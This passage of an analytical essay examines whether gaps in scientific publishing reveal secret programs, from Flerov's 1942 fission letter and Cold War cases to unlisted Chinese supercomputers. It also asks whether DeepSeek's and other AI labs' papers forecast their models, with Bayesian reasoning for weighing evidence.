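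Khlopin and Flerov agreed about the secrecy but disagreed about whether anyone could build a bomb in time, and the missing papers couldn't settle that question. Flerov turned out to be right, since the United States used two bombs in August 1945.

### Did the letter change anything?

According to Dyakov and Gurevich, Soviet intelligence had a copy of a report by the MAUD Committee, the British body that had studied the bomb, by October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote to Stalin. The report gave the committee's reasoning and recommendations, which Flerov could not have learned from a gap in the journals.

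Flerov wrote to several people in the spring and summer of 1942, including Stalin's secretary and Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science on the State Defence Committee, the Soviet war cabinet. Kaftanov had visited the Berlin laboratory where fission was discovered and understood what Flerov was talking about. In August he received material from military intelligence. He later recalled that this material and Flerov's letter had together led him and the physicist Abram Ioffe to propose a research center for atomic weapons. On 28 September Stalin signed an order for the Academy to resume its uranium research and report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible.

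Kaftanov published this account in 1985, more than 40 years after the events, so he may have misremembered how much each source influenced him. Dyakov and Gurevich add that nobody knows what became of the originals of Flerov's letters to the government, so it is hard to be sure that Stalin read the one addressed to him.

Historians disagree about what prompted the Kremlin's interest. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute it to intelligence reports. The Wilson Center, which publishes translated Soviet documents, says that both scientists and spies prodded Stalin. The New York Review of Books doubts that the letter would have been enough by itself.

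Some of the institutions that tell the story have a stake in how it is told. The Academy and Flerov's old institute have reason to emphasise the scientists' role. Russia's foreign intelligence service released its own papers on atomic espionage in 1992, apparently to repair its reputation, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998).

An earlier appeal supports the view that a letter alone wasn't enough. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) asked for a military nuclear program in February 1941, despite criticism from leading Moscow scientists, but didn't get one. He and a colleague had already submitted a bomb design, which Khlopin had reviewed unfavourably. Flerov wrote at a better time, when the government also had foreign reports that supported his conclusion.

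Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the spies' reports but made them easier to believe. A stolen document might be a deception, and few Soviet officials could judge its physics. Flerov had reached a similar conclusion from public journals, without seeing the British report, so his letter was independent evidence.

Even so, the program started small. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of it, was still pleading for more support in September 1944.

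### What the secrecy gained

Germany would have learned more from the papers than the Soviets learned from their absence from the journals. The best example is a measurement of carbon that Fermi and Herbert Anderson made at Columbia in 1940. Most reactor designs need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. Carbon was the only practical candidate the Columbia group had, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many neutrons. Fermi and Anderson found it absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret.

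Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They switched to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. He is right to be cautious, because a working reactor would still have left Germany a long way from a bomb. But the figure would at least have given the Germans a reason to check their own result.

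The secrecy also affected friendly scientists. When Joliot's colleagues fled to Britain, they brought their preference for deuterium with them, and the British then regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

The secrecy delayed the Soviet Union less. In March 1943 Kurchatov learned from intelligence reports that his program should include plutonium, the element in Turner's withheld paper. By July he was planning reactors that used graphite, a form of carbon. Breit's committee could keep a paper out of a journal but could not stop spies from copying the same information later.

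The secrecy was probably worth it. It may have deprived Germany of its best route to a reactor, and the Soviets learned little from the missing papers that their spies hadn't already reported.

### Why Flerov could read the gap

Flerov's field was small enough for one reader to follow nearly all the important work. A Soviet conference on nuclear physics in 1937 drew about 120 scientists, and only two laboratories in the world were measuring fission neutrons in early 1939. Zeldovich and Khariton cited almost all the important work in a single review.

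Flerov also knew whose papers to look for. Soviet physicists had met some of these people, including Joliot and Victor Weisskopf, the friend who signed Szilard's cable to Paris. Both had attended a 1933 Soviet conference that Kurchatov, later Flerov's teacher, helped to organise. When well-known authors who had published regularly all stopped, Flerov could hardly attribute it to one person's illness or change of job.

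Nearly all important American physics papers went through the *Physical Review*, so Flerov needed to check very few journals. This concentration also made the gap more abrupt, because one committee could stop almost all the papers within weeks. If physicists had stopped publishing one at a time over several years, he might not have noticed.

Flerov's inference depended most on his expertise. A librarian could have counted the missing papers, but Flerov knew which experiments should have come next and why an army would care about the results. McMillan and Abelson were also experts, but they had missed the military importance of their own discovery.

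AI as a whole meets almost none of these conditions. So many AI papers appear each year that even the best-informed reader wouldn't notice if a few dozen important ones were missing. An analyst who follows the 20 main researchers at one laboratory is closer to Flerov's position, but only if those researchers used to publish regularly.

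## Testing whether a silence means a secret program

Flerov could interpret the absence of fission papers because he already knew who should have been writing them. Similarly, an analyst who watches a Chinese AI laboratory needs a list of its researchers and a record of how much each normally publishes before anyone stops publishing. A secret program here means work that a government has classified, as opposed to methods that a company hides from its rivals.

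### How to run the test

The analyst first chooses whom to watch, perhaps the 20 main researchers at one laboratory. For a Chinese laboratory, the list should give names in Chinese characters, because many different Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet and a database may merge two people into one. The analyst also defines silence at this stage, for example as a year without a paper, preprint or patent application.

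The next step is to estimate each person's normal output from several earlier years. A single very productive year is a bad guide, since the following year would probably be quieter anyway.

The analyst also has to allow for disclosure lag. Suppose a researcher joins a secret project in January 2025. Papers she has already submitted to journals keep coming out until the autumn, so 2026 is her first year without publications. The analyst has to wait for that year to end and for the databases to catch up, and may not be sure of the silence until well into 2027. Preprints shorten the wait, but patent applications can lengthen it.

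The analyst then looks at researchers elsewhere in the same field and with the same kind of employer. If 10% of them also went quiet, that is a rough estimate of how often researchers go quiet for ordinary reasons.

Finally, the analyst checks the ordinary causes one by one.

| Ordinary cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| A move to a company | Patent applications and company web pages |
| Commercial secrecy | Whether colleagues at the same company stopped too |
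| Illness, retirement or a management job | University pages and local news |
| A closed database | Whether unrelated authors vanished as well |
| A boycott | Whether papers are missing from only one conference |
| A switch to publishing in Chinese | The person's Chinese name in CNKI |
| A change of topic | A search by author instead of by subject |
| A line of research that has run its course | Whether foreign researchers dropped it too |

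The test works only on people who have published. If a secret project hires students before their first papers, the students leave no gap in the publication record.

### Silent years that happen by chance

If an author's papers arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of an empty year is:

chance of a silent year = e^(−average number of papers a year)

For someone who averages four papers a year, this is e^−4, or 1.8%. For someone who averages one, it is 37%.

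An author who averages four papers a year has about a 1.8% chance of publishing nothing in a given year, so among 2,000 such authors, about 37 will be silent by chance. If a tenth of the 2,000 have some connection with defence research, so will about four of the 37. An analyst who started with the silent authors and then looked into their backgrounds would find those four and might take them as evidence of a secret program. Fixing a short list of authors in advance reduces this problem, but even with a list of 20, there is a 31% chance that at least one will have a silent year.

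Real output is more irregular than the formula implies. Papers often come in batches, because one project can produce several and conferences have deadlines. If every project produces two papers that come out together, four papers a year means only two independent events, and the chance of an empty year rises to e^−2, or 13.5%. Some people also publish much more than others. If half of the 2,000 authors average seven papers a year and the other half average one, the overall average is still four, but about 370 of them will have a silent year, nearly all of them from the less productive half. The analyst therefore needs a separate estimate for each person.

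A group silence is good evidence that something happened to the group, but the analyst still has to find out what. If 20 authors each average four papers a year and publish independently, the chance that five or more of them publish nothing in a given year is about 1 in 40,000. But members of a laboratory write papers together, which makes a shared silence more likely. If five people always publish jointly, the chance that all five publish nothing in a given year is 1.8%, the same as for one of them. Laboratory members also share an employer, a funder and often a building, so one ordinary decision can stop them all from publishing.

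### From a silence to a probability

Suppose 1% of laboratories like the one on the list have a secret program. Suppose also that a laboratory goes silent 60% of the time if it has such a program and 10% of the time if it doesn't. By the same arithmetic as for the friend who stopped answering messages, 6 of every 1,000 laboratories have a program and go silent, and 99 go silent without one. The chance that a silent laboratory has a secret program is therefore:

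6 ÷ (6 + 99) = 5.7%

The silence makes a secret program almost six times as likely, but an analyst who reported one after every such silence would still be wrong 94% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the rate of silence among laboratories with nothing to hide from a foreign government. The next table holds the 1% and the 60% fixed and changes only that rate.

| Chance of silence without a secret program | Chance of a secret program after a silence |
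|---|---|
| 1% | 38% |
| 10% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 1.0% |

The first row might fit a university department where everyone needs papers to be promoted. The last two rows are closer to a company that hides its methods from competitors. Over half of AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion have never led a paper, so if such a company doesn't publish, that is almost no evidence of classified work.

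An analyst can estimate the chance of an innocent silence from the comparison group. The 60% is harder to check, because the secret programs outsiders know about are the ones somebody found, and those may have been unusually careless. The starting figure of 1% is also a judgement. If it were 10%, the same silence would raise the probability of a secret program to 40%, so two analysts who agree about the literature can still reach different conclusions.

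### The supercomputers missing from the TOP500

Outsiders have correctly interpreted at least one Chinese silence. The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, but it includes a machine only if the operator runs a standard calculation and submits the result. According to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, China had completed prototypes of three exascale computers, which can do at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second, but none was on the list. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, told reporter Holly Chik that he knew the machines existed and that researchers had written papers about using them.

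The Next Platform, a computing news site, reported in October 2021 that China had two exascale machines and that the Chinese had discussed them quietly, in papers about how well they ran real scientific programs. At a conference soon afterwards, David Kahaner, who follows Asian technology, gave sustained speeds of 1.05 exaflops (10¹⁸ calculations a second) for Sunway OceanLight and 1.3 exaflops for Tianhe-3. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* found that some of his information matched peer-reviewed papers. An earlier report had put Tianhe-3 at 1.05 exaflops, so outsiders were more certain that the machine existed than of how fast it was.

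Absence from the list would have been poor evidence by itself, because a machine could be missing for several reasons. Data Center Dynamics reported that the third computer might be late. Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online* attributes the missing entries to China's fear of attracting American regulators and more sanctions. China's own ranking also left out its exascale machines, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers*. Analysts got the right answer because the machines still appeared in the scientific literature. A supercomputer has many users, and scientists who have run a record simulation want to publish it.

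Anyone who relied on the TOP500 rankings would have badly misjudged the pace of Chinese progress. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) announced in June that a previously unlisted Chinese machine had taken first place with 2.198 exaflops. The last Chinese machine to lead the list, Sunway TaihuLight, had reached 0.093 exaflops. The list therefore shows a jump of nearly 24 times, but LineShine was only about twice as fast as OceanLight reportedly was, and OceanLight had been running since 2021. LineShine's appearance also didn't mean that China had resumed full disclosure. In November, TOP500 (2026) said that no other big Chinese system had been reported.

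### Soviet silences

American analysts did much worse with Soviet parapsychology, the study of supposed powers such as telepathy. *Soviets Possibly Lead US in Applied Parapsychology Studies*, a top-secret CIA report from 1975, reviewed Soviet papers on six topics, including moving objects by thought. In the 1960s, Soviet authors had published one or two sensible articles on each topic, then nothing more. Some of them seemed to have stopped publishing altogether. The CIA admitted that the literature didn't show whether the research had ended or continued in secret. It still suggested that the Soviets could be ahead of the United States if they had carried on with some success.

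One or two articles are hardly enough to establish a normal rate of publication. If a topic produced one paper every two years on average, 61% of years would have no papers by chance. Research into something that doesn't work also tends to stop after a paper or two. Another CIA document describes leading Soviet psychologists warning against charlatans and badly controlled experiments. Journal editors who agreed would have had good reason to reject such papers.

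Two years later, a longer CIA study, *Soviet and East European Parapsychology Research* (1977), traced the drop in information to a change in Soviet policy in about 1968, when the authorities suppressed independent researchers and cut their contacts with the West. Some reports took the crackdown at face value, while others held that the government was hiding a secret program behind the bad publicity. The CIA favored the second explanation, partly because Soviet émigrés had named scientists and institutes. It also argued that the poor quality of the papers still being published gave the program "an effective cover".

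By that reasoning, the good early papers showed the researchers were competent, the missing papers showed the work was secret, and the bad papers were camouflage. It is hard to think of a Soviet publication record that would have counted against the idea, so the actual record was not evidence for it.

The émigrés' accounts were better evidence, and the Soviet Union may well have had a secret program. The false alarm was mainly about what the program could do. The CIA judged that the program had probably had at least some success, though the agency admitted it knew of no specific results, and fifty years later nobody has shown that telepathy works.

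#### The vanishing beam teams

Wells (1987) made a more careful argument from silence in *Soviet Research on the Transport of Intense Relativistic Electron Beams*, a RAND Corporation review of 15 years of Soviet papers on sending powerful electron beams through air. This research is relevant to fusion reactors and possibly to weapons. Five important experimental teams had stopped publishing on any subject around the start of the 1980s, while five newer teams were publishing similar research. Wells reasoned that the old teams had either disbanded or moved to classified work and left the publishable part to the new ones. Wells thought the second more probable, because scientists from a disbanded team would be unlikely to give up research completely.

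Wells was right to follow whole teams and to ask what the innocent explanation would predict. But the report describes a "total absence" of the earlier authors from the literature of the 1980s, even though its own bibliography includes papers from 1980 and 1982 by members of one of the vanished teams, in Kharkov. Two of the five efforts had been short and limited to begin with. Wells also needed a comparison group to see how often Soviet teams in unrelated fields stopped publishing.

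The timing of the research was also uncertain. To allow for delays in disclosure, Wells counted each author as active from a year before their first paper until a year after their last. The number of papers more than tripled between 1983 and 1984, but Wells couldn't tell whether the research had grown or the censors had released a backlog of older work.

Wells called the disappearances only an "indirect hint" of military involvement. The published experiments used weak beams over distances of three meters or less, so they couldn't show that the Soviets had a weapon program. But Wells also inferred that the authorities were censoring work on guiding beams with lasers, because the main Soviet experiment dated from 1974 and no recent papers had appeared. This inference is much weaker than the argument about the five teams, since one experiment isn't enough reason to expect more papers.

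#### The 1977 beam-weapon scare

A decade earlier, General George Keegan, who had just retired as head of US Air Force intelligence, had warned that the Soviets were close to a particle-beam weapon that could destroy missiles. Robinson (1977), in *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons*, says that Keegan's evidence came from satellites, published Soviet papers and visits between physicists, so this famous false alarm owed little to missing papers. One American physicist told Robinson that the field had few secrets.

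Keegan's main evidence was a site near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia. Pike (1992), in *The Death-Beam Gap*, explains that the Soviets were testing reactors for a nuclear rocket there. The large building that supposedly held a particle accelerator was the reactor test facility, and the underground spheres were tanks for liquid hydrogen.

Soviet secrecy contributed to the mistake. The Soviets hadn't announced a nuclear rocket program, and the United States had already given up its own. Pike found no sign that any American analyst had suggested rocket tests as an explanation, although Robinson reports about 20 other theories, including a test site for commercial reactors. Semipalatinsk did have an unannounced program, but it wasn't the one Keegan feared, so evidence that a laboratory is hiding something isn't enough to establish what it is hiding.

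### Programs that keep publishing

Conversely, a laboratory that publishes normally may still have a secret program. On the figures used earlier, 40% of laboratories with a secret program keep publishing, compared with 90% of those without one. Continued publication would therefore lower the probability of a secret program from 1% to about 0.4%. That is some reassurance, but it depends on the laboratory making no effort to look normal.

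A secret program can look normal with little effort. A laboratory could move five of its 20 senior researchers to secret work and ask the others to add their absent colleagues' names to papers. It could also hold back finished papers and release them gradually. For a researcher who averages four papers a year, a stock of 12 would cover three years. If secret programs did this well enough to fall silent only 10% of the time, the same rate as everyone else, an analyst couldn't use either silence or normal output to tell them apart.

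Such decoy papers take work to write, and over time an expert may notice that they contain no new experiments. An analyst can also check whether the missing researchers still appear as first or last authors, or only in the middle of long lists. The computing reported in AI papers is another clue. If a laboratory has bought thousands of chips and its papers describe experiments on eight, it is using the rest for something else, though that could be a commercial product.

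Open publication can also include sensitive work, because countries disagree about what is sensitive. In 1976 the Soviet physicist Leonid Rudakov described his fusion research at an American weapons laboratory, and according to Robinson the US government then classified much of what he had said. Wells lists Rudakov's team among those still publishing on electron beams in the 1980s.

### A hypothetical Chinese laboratory

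Several features of a silence affect how much weight it deserves.

| More weight | Less weight |
|---|---|
| The authors published often and steadily | They published rarely or in bursts |
| Most of the group stopped within a few months | One person stopped |
| Similar groups carried on | The whole field or country shows a dip |
| Papers stopped in English and Chinese | Papers are missing from one database or conference |
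| The authors need papers for their careers | The authors work for a company with rivals |
| They still seem to work at the laboratory | They have moved or retired |
| The subject has open problems and an obvious secret use | The subject has run its course |

An imaginary university laboratory in Chengdu studies how AI can find flaws in software. From 2020 to 2024, its 12 senior researchers each averaged four papers a year. In 2026, ten of them publish nothing in Chinese or English, although the university's website still lists them as staff. Similar laboratories at other Chinese universities publish as usual, so a new national rule or a database fault is an unlikely explanation.

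This silence has nearly every feature in the left-hand column. Suppose such a pattern is 30% likely if the laboratory has a secret program and 1% likely if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 30, which raises a starting probability of 1% to 23%. That justifies a closer look, but a secret program is still less likely than not.

The next piece of evidence could greatly raise or lower the probability. If six of the ten appeared as inventors on a software company's patent applications, and that were 20 times as likely without a secret program as with one, the probability would fall to about 1.5%. If instead the laboratory asked for bids to build a computer room for classified work, and that were five times as likely with a secret program as without one, the probability would rise to 60%.

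Now suppose the same ten people work for a company that has just decided to stop sharing its methods, so all ten fell silent because of one decision. If companies make such decisions 25% of the time without any secret program, and the other figures stay the same, the silence raises the probability from 1% to only 1.2%.

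## Whether publications predicted capability in known cases

Publications have been a poor guide to which companies and countries have the best AI models, but a fairly good guide to how one Chinese company, DeepSeek, would build its next models. Analysts can check both findings because the companies later released their models and outsiders tested them.

### Rankings by papers and by models

China published the most AI papers in 2024, followed by India and then the United States, according to Stanford HAI's count. But the best models come from the United States, followed by China, and no Indian model is close to either country's best. China's Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The most cited papers were a better guide to capability, since the United States still narrowly led China in Stanford HAI's top 100 for 2024.

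Ranking companies by their publications was also misleading. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) found that Google's researchers had written nearly one in seven of the industry's AI papers and received most of the citations. But OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 first, and Google spent years catching up. Google's papers may have shown that it had enough good researchers to recover, but they did not indicate that a much smaller company would overtake it.

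A stable citation ranking can still be a poor forecast. *Who is leading in AI?* found the same top five companies by total citations whether it counted citations over two years after publication or thirteen. It ranked Baidu ahead of the other Chinese companies, but by 2026 the strongest Chinese models came from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The ranking couldn't have included DeepSeek, which was founded a month after the data ended in June 2023.

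Megvii, the face-recognition company, is the clearest case of many citations without a leading language model. In the study by Ioannidis and his colleagues, it ranked second to OpenAI in citations among highly valued AI start-ups. The study also covered Moonshot, which built Kimi K2.6, so Megvii ranked above it, according to *Science* magazine's report, reprinted in the Roughly Daily blog post *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*.

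American labs show the opposite mismatch. In 2023, OpenAI stopped describing how it built its best models, but the models kept improving. GPT-5.5 is about 8 points above GPT-5 on Epoch's index. An analyst who took the missing details as a sign of slower progress would have been wrong.

### DeepSeek before January 2025

On 27 January 2025, the American chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors had realised that DeepSeek's new R1 model was about as good as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and that DeepSeek claimed to have trained the model R1 was built on very cheaply. Most of this information had been public for weeks or months.

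| Date | What DeepSeek made public |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | A paper on DeepSeekMoE, a cheaper kind of mixture of experts |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath, a paper on a small model that nearly matched GPT-4 on competition mathematics |
| May 2024 | The V2 model, its weights and a detailed report, at 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million tokens of input |
| June 2024 | Coder-V2, a programming model that DeepSeek compared with GPT-4 Turbo |
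| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, a reasoning model that anyone could try online |
| 26 December 2024 | The V3 model, its weights and a report giving a training cost of $5.6 million |
| 20 January 2025 | R1, its weights and a paper on how DeepSeek trained it |

The DeepSeekMath paper was the most important clue to R1. It introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train R1 eleven months later. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. Earlier methods usually needed a second model to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the computation needed to run that model.

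The V3 report also mentioned R1 by name, because DeepSeek had used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. A careful reader would have known in December that R1 existed and was already useful inside the company.

Chinese competitors noticed DeepSeek first. Within weeks of V2's release, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had all cut their prices. Some foreigners noticed too. SemiAnalysis, an American chip-industry research firm, wrote about V2's low running costs in May 2024. That November, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. On the day V3 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, praised it for how little computing it had used.

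Others were surprised for several reasons. Few investors read technical reports, and V3's came out the day after Christmas. DeepSeek had grown out of a hedge fund and was only 18 months old, so many lists of important Chinese labs would have left it out. R1-Lite-Preview came with DeepSeek's own test scores but no paper or weights. Many people also misunderstood the $5.6 million, which covered V3's final training but none of the research and experiments before it. Part of the surprise was that DeepSeek's app had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, which no paper could have predicted.

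The clues about DeepSeek look more obvious now than they did at the time. 01.AI, another Chinese start-up, showed similar signs in October 2024. Its Yi-Lightning model was cheap to use and, according to the company, had cost only about $3 million to train. Voters on Arena ranked it among the world's best. A few months later, 01.AI gave up training very large models. An analyst who had raised the alarm about every cheap, highly ranked Chinese model would have been right about DeepSeek but would also have raised a false alarm about 01.AI.

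### Method papers as advance notice

DeepSeek kept publishing its methods after R1, and several later appeared in its models.

#### Sparse attention

A standard language model compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a great deal of computation in a long document. In February 2025, *Native Sparse Attention* described a method that takes less. The model briefly summarizes blocks of text, then selects the most important tokens and processes them in detail.

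DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released experimentally that September and in full in December, used part of the idea. It selected tokens but didn't summarise blocks first. Its report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), cites the earlier paper. V4, released in April 2026, was closer to the original design. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model compresses the text, then selects from the compressed version, and also keeps the most recent tokens in full. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needed 27% as much computing per token as V3.2.

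#### mHC

A model passes information through many layers, and each layer normally adds its result to what it received. Hyper-connections, an earlier method, replaced this single stream of information with several streams that the model could mix at every layer. This improved performance but could make training unstable. If each layer amplified a signal by 14%, 60 layers would amplify it about 2,600 times. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured peak amplification of about 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters.

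Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), allows only mixtures in which no weight is negative and every row and column of weights adds up to 1:

| | From stream 1 | From stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **New stream 1** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **New stream 2** | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the streams hold 10 and 20, the new ones hold 12 and 18. The total is still 30, and neither stream can exceed the larger original value. Repeating the mixing at every layer doesn't change this.

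The paper came out on 31 December 2025, and DeepSeek's V4 used the same constraint four months later. Xie and colleagues mentioned that "in-house large-scale training" had gone well and had taken only 6.7% longer, a strong hint that DeepSeek planned to use the method in a large model.

#### Engram

In January 2026, DeepSeek researchers described Engram, a large table in which a model can look up stored information instead of recomputing it. An analyst might reasonably have expected Engram in V4, but V4 didn't include it, and the V4 report listed this type of module as something to explore in future. Engram appeared that September in V4.1-Flash, with 196 billion parameters of its own, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

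| Method | Published | First full use in a DeepSeek model | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | February 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 11 months |
| Sparse attention, selection only | February 2025 | V3.2, September to December 2025 | 7 to 10 months |
| Sparse attention, summaries and selection | February 2025 | V4, April 2026 | 14 months |
| mHC | December 2025 | V4, April 2026 | 4 months |
| Engram | January 2026 | V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 8 months |

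The arXiv copy of the V4 report is from June 2026, but *DashAttention* (2026) cites a copy that was on Hugging Face by 28 April. An analyst who used the June date would overestimate the notice by two months.

The V4 report was a good forecast of the next model. Its closing pages said that DeepSeek would simplify the design, try sparser embedding modules such as Engram, make the model respond faster, and enable it to handle images. V4.1-Flash included all four changes about five months later.

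#### What the papers missed

DeepSeek's own papers gave no advance sign of some important changes to its models. V4 used Muon, a training algorithm that other researchers had published in 2024. V4.1-Flash is split into two halves so that it can read long inputs with fewer computing resources, an idea adapted from a 2024 paper on a design called YOCO. To foresee either change, an analyst would have had to read other researchers' papers and guess what DeepSeek would borrow.

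The methods in the table are also a biased sample, because DeepSeek adopted all of them. To estimate how often a DeepSeek paper predicts a DeepSeek model, an analyst would also need to count the published methods that the company did not adopt. Liang is an author of the papers on sparse attention, mHC and Engram, so his name might help identify the serious projects. But he signs many of the company's papers, which may include some on methods it never adopted.

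Even a correct forecast of the method leaves out most of what determines a model's quality. Xie and colleagues tested mHC on models with 27 billion parameters, while V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, about 59 times as many. A reader could not have learned from the mHC paper how large V4 would be or how well it would do on tests.

DeepSeek's reports are less reliable about quality than about methods. The V4 report estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, while CAISI put it about eight months behind overall. In DeepSeek's own test of 30 programming tasks, V4-Pro solved 67%, one task fewer than the 70% solved by Claude Opus 4.5, an American model five months older. The V4.1-Flash report claims that the model matches closed frontier models on "the vast majority of benchmarks", though it also notes gaps in expert scientific work and in handling images.

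### Formal tests

Researchers have tried to predict nuclear research from publications, and their results give some idea of how accurate such forecasts are. In *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment*, Kas, Khadka and colleagues (2012) looked at what scientific networks could show about countries' ability to produce nuclear weapons. Testing such an assessment requires comparing it with the countries' actual capabilities.

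*Inverse Reinforcement Learning based Bayesian Goal Inference Method* (Thomas, Weems and colleagues, 2023) tested whether software could tell from researchers' earlier papers that they were heading for a later one that was already known. The team, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, chose a 2008 paper about OPAL, a research reactor in Australia. Five of its authors had published before.

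The test had three steps:

1. The researchers sorted about 29,000 papers by topic and treated each author's career as a path from one topic to another.
2. They trained the software on other authors' paths to four different destinations, one of which was the topic of the OPAL paper.
3. They showed it the five authors' paths one move at a time and asked which destination was most likely.

| Moves observed, out of 14 | Authors with the right destination | Error rate |
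|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 40% |
| 11 | 4 of 5 | 20% |

The result is weaker than it looks. Someone guessing at random among four destinations would get at least three of five right about 10% of the time. Thomas and colleagues also built their map of topics from nearly all of the five authors' papers, including later ones that the software was supposed to anticipate. All five authors did reach the destination, so the test can't show how often the method would falsely flag someone heading elsewhere, which an agency would need to know before screening thousands of scientists.

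The software was also predicting a publication that came out after OPAL had started operating in August 2006. A later version of the study, *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications* (Thomas, Weems and colleagues, 2024), described the work as a proof of concept.

A larger test also covered AI. In *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (2023), Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues trained software to predict whom scientists would work with and what they would publish on. The software ranked the possible answers to each question and scored 1 if the right answer came first, a half if second, a third if third, and so on.

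| What the software predicted | Average score in AI | Average score in nuclear research |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist's next coauthors | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| The institution a scientist would work with | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| The topic a scientist would publish on | 0.53 | 0.22 |

A score of 0.53 is about what the software would get if the right topic usually came second on its list. This is useful for deciding which papers to look out for. But Horawalavithana and colleagues use "capability" to mean a topic that someone publishes on, so a high score doesn't mean the software can predict how good a laboratory's technology will be. The software also did worse on collaborations outside the United States, which an American agency would probably care about most, and in nuclear research it did worst on Chinese ones.

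None of these studies tested whether publications predict the quality of AI models. A good test would use only data available by a set date to forecast which labs would have the best models a year later, and would include labs that published a lot and then fell behind.

### How to combine several signs

An analyst rarely has just one sign. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a little-known laboratory will release a leading model within a year. Odds of 10% are 1 to 9. The laboratory then publishes an impressive method, and later an outside tester finds that its current model is surprisingly good. If each sign is three times as likely when a leading model is coming as when it isn't, and the signs are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by both ratios:

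1 to 9 × 3 × 3 = 9 to 9, or 50%

Now suppose the second sign is a news article that repeats the claims in the laboratory's paper. It adds nothing, because the article would have appeared whether or not the claims were true. The analyst should multiply only once:

1 to 9 × 3 = 3 to 9, or 25%

Many real signs fall between these extremes. For the second sign, the analyst needs the likelihood ratio *given that the first has already appeared*. Say the first sign is a report of cheap training and the second is a low price. Once a laboratory has reported cheap training, it might also set a low price 80% of the time if a leading model is coming and 60% of the time if it isn't. The second ratio is then 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33:

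1 to 9 × 3 × 1.33 = 4 to 9, or about 31%

The mistake gets worse with more signs. Five independent signs, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the probability from 10% to 96%. If four of them only repeated the first, the correct probability would still be 25%. An analyst who counted a company's preprint, its blog post, the press coverage, the citations and a conference talk as five separate signs could become almost certain on the basis of one claim.

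In 2024, DeepSeek published a report on its V2 model, offered the model at a low price and released its weights. The report and the price were partly the same evidence, since DeepSeek said that V2's efficient design allowed the price. The price still added something, because a company that lost money on every customer would struggle to keep it that low. The weights added more, because outsiders could run V2 themselves and get results that didn't depend on DeepSeek's honesty.

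Two signs shouldn't count separately if an analyst who learned that the first was false would also stop believing the second.

### Do publications still give warning?

The best evidence that publications predict capability comes from DeepSeek, whose papers described major parts of its models 4 to 14 months before those models came out. That is enough time to be useful to an analyst who wants to know whether the next Chinese model will handle long documents efficiently or need fewer advanced chips to run. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues, in the article that Roughly Daily reprinted, that it doesn't matter whether companies publish in journals or on blogs, as long as they release enough code, data or weights for others to check the work. By that standard, DeepSeek's publications are far better evidence than a count of its journal papers would suggest.

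The best evidence that publications no longer show what the most advanced models can do comes from the American labs. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published test scores and said the model improved with more time to think, but it didn't explain how it had trained the model. A foreign analyst could have found a clue in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper from May 2023 about rewarding a model for each correct step in a mathematical solution. But the analyst couldn't have learned from the paper when OpenAI would have a reasoning model, how good it would be or whether it would use that method. Researchers outside the company learned more about how to train such a model from DeepSeek's R1 paper in January 2025.

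National paper counts track frontier capability even less closely. *Network Evolution and National Interests* (2026), a study of scientific collaboration between countries, describes publication data as "lagging indicators of scientific activity". For AI models the problem goes beyond delay, because the 2026 data will still omit work that the labs never wrote up.

DeepSeek's publications are worth reading closely as long as the company keeps describing its methods. But its record is a poor reason to expect the same warning of new capabilities from OpenAI, or from a Chinese lab that stops publishing.
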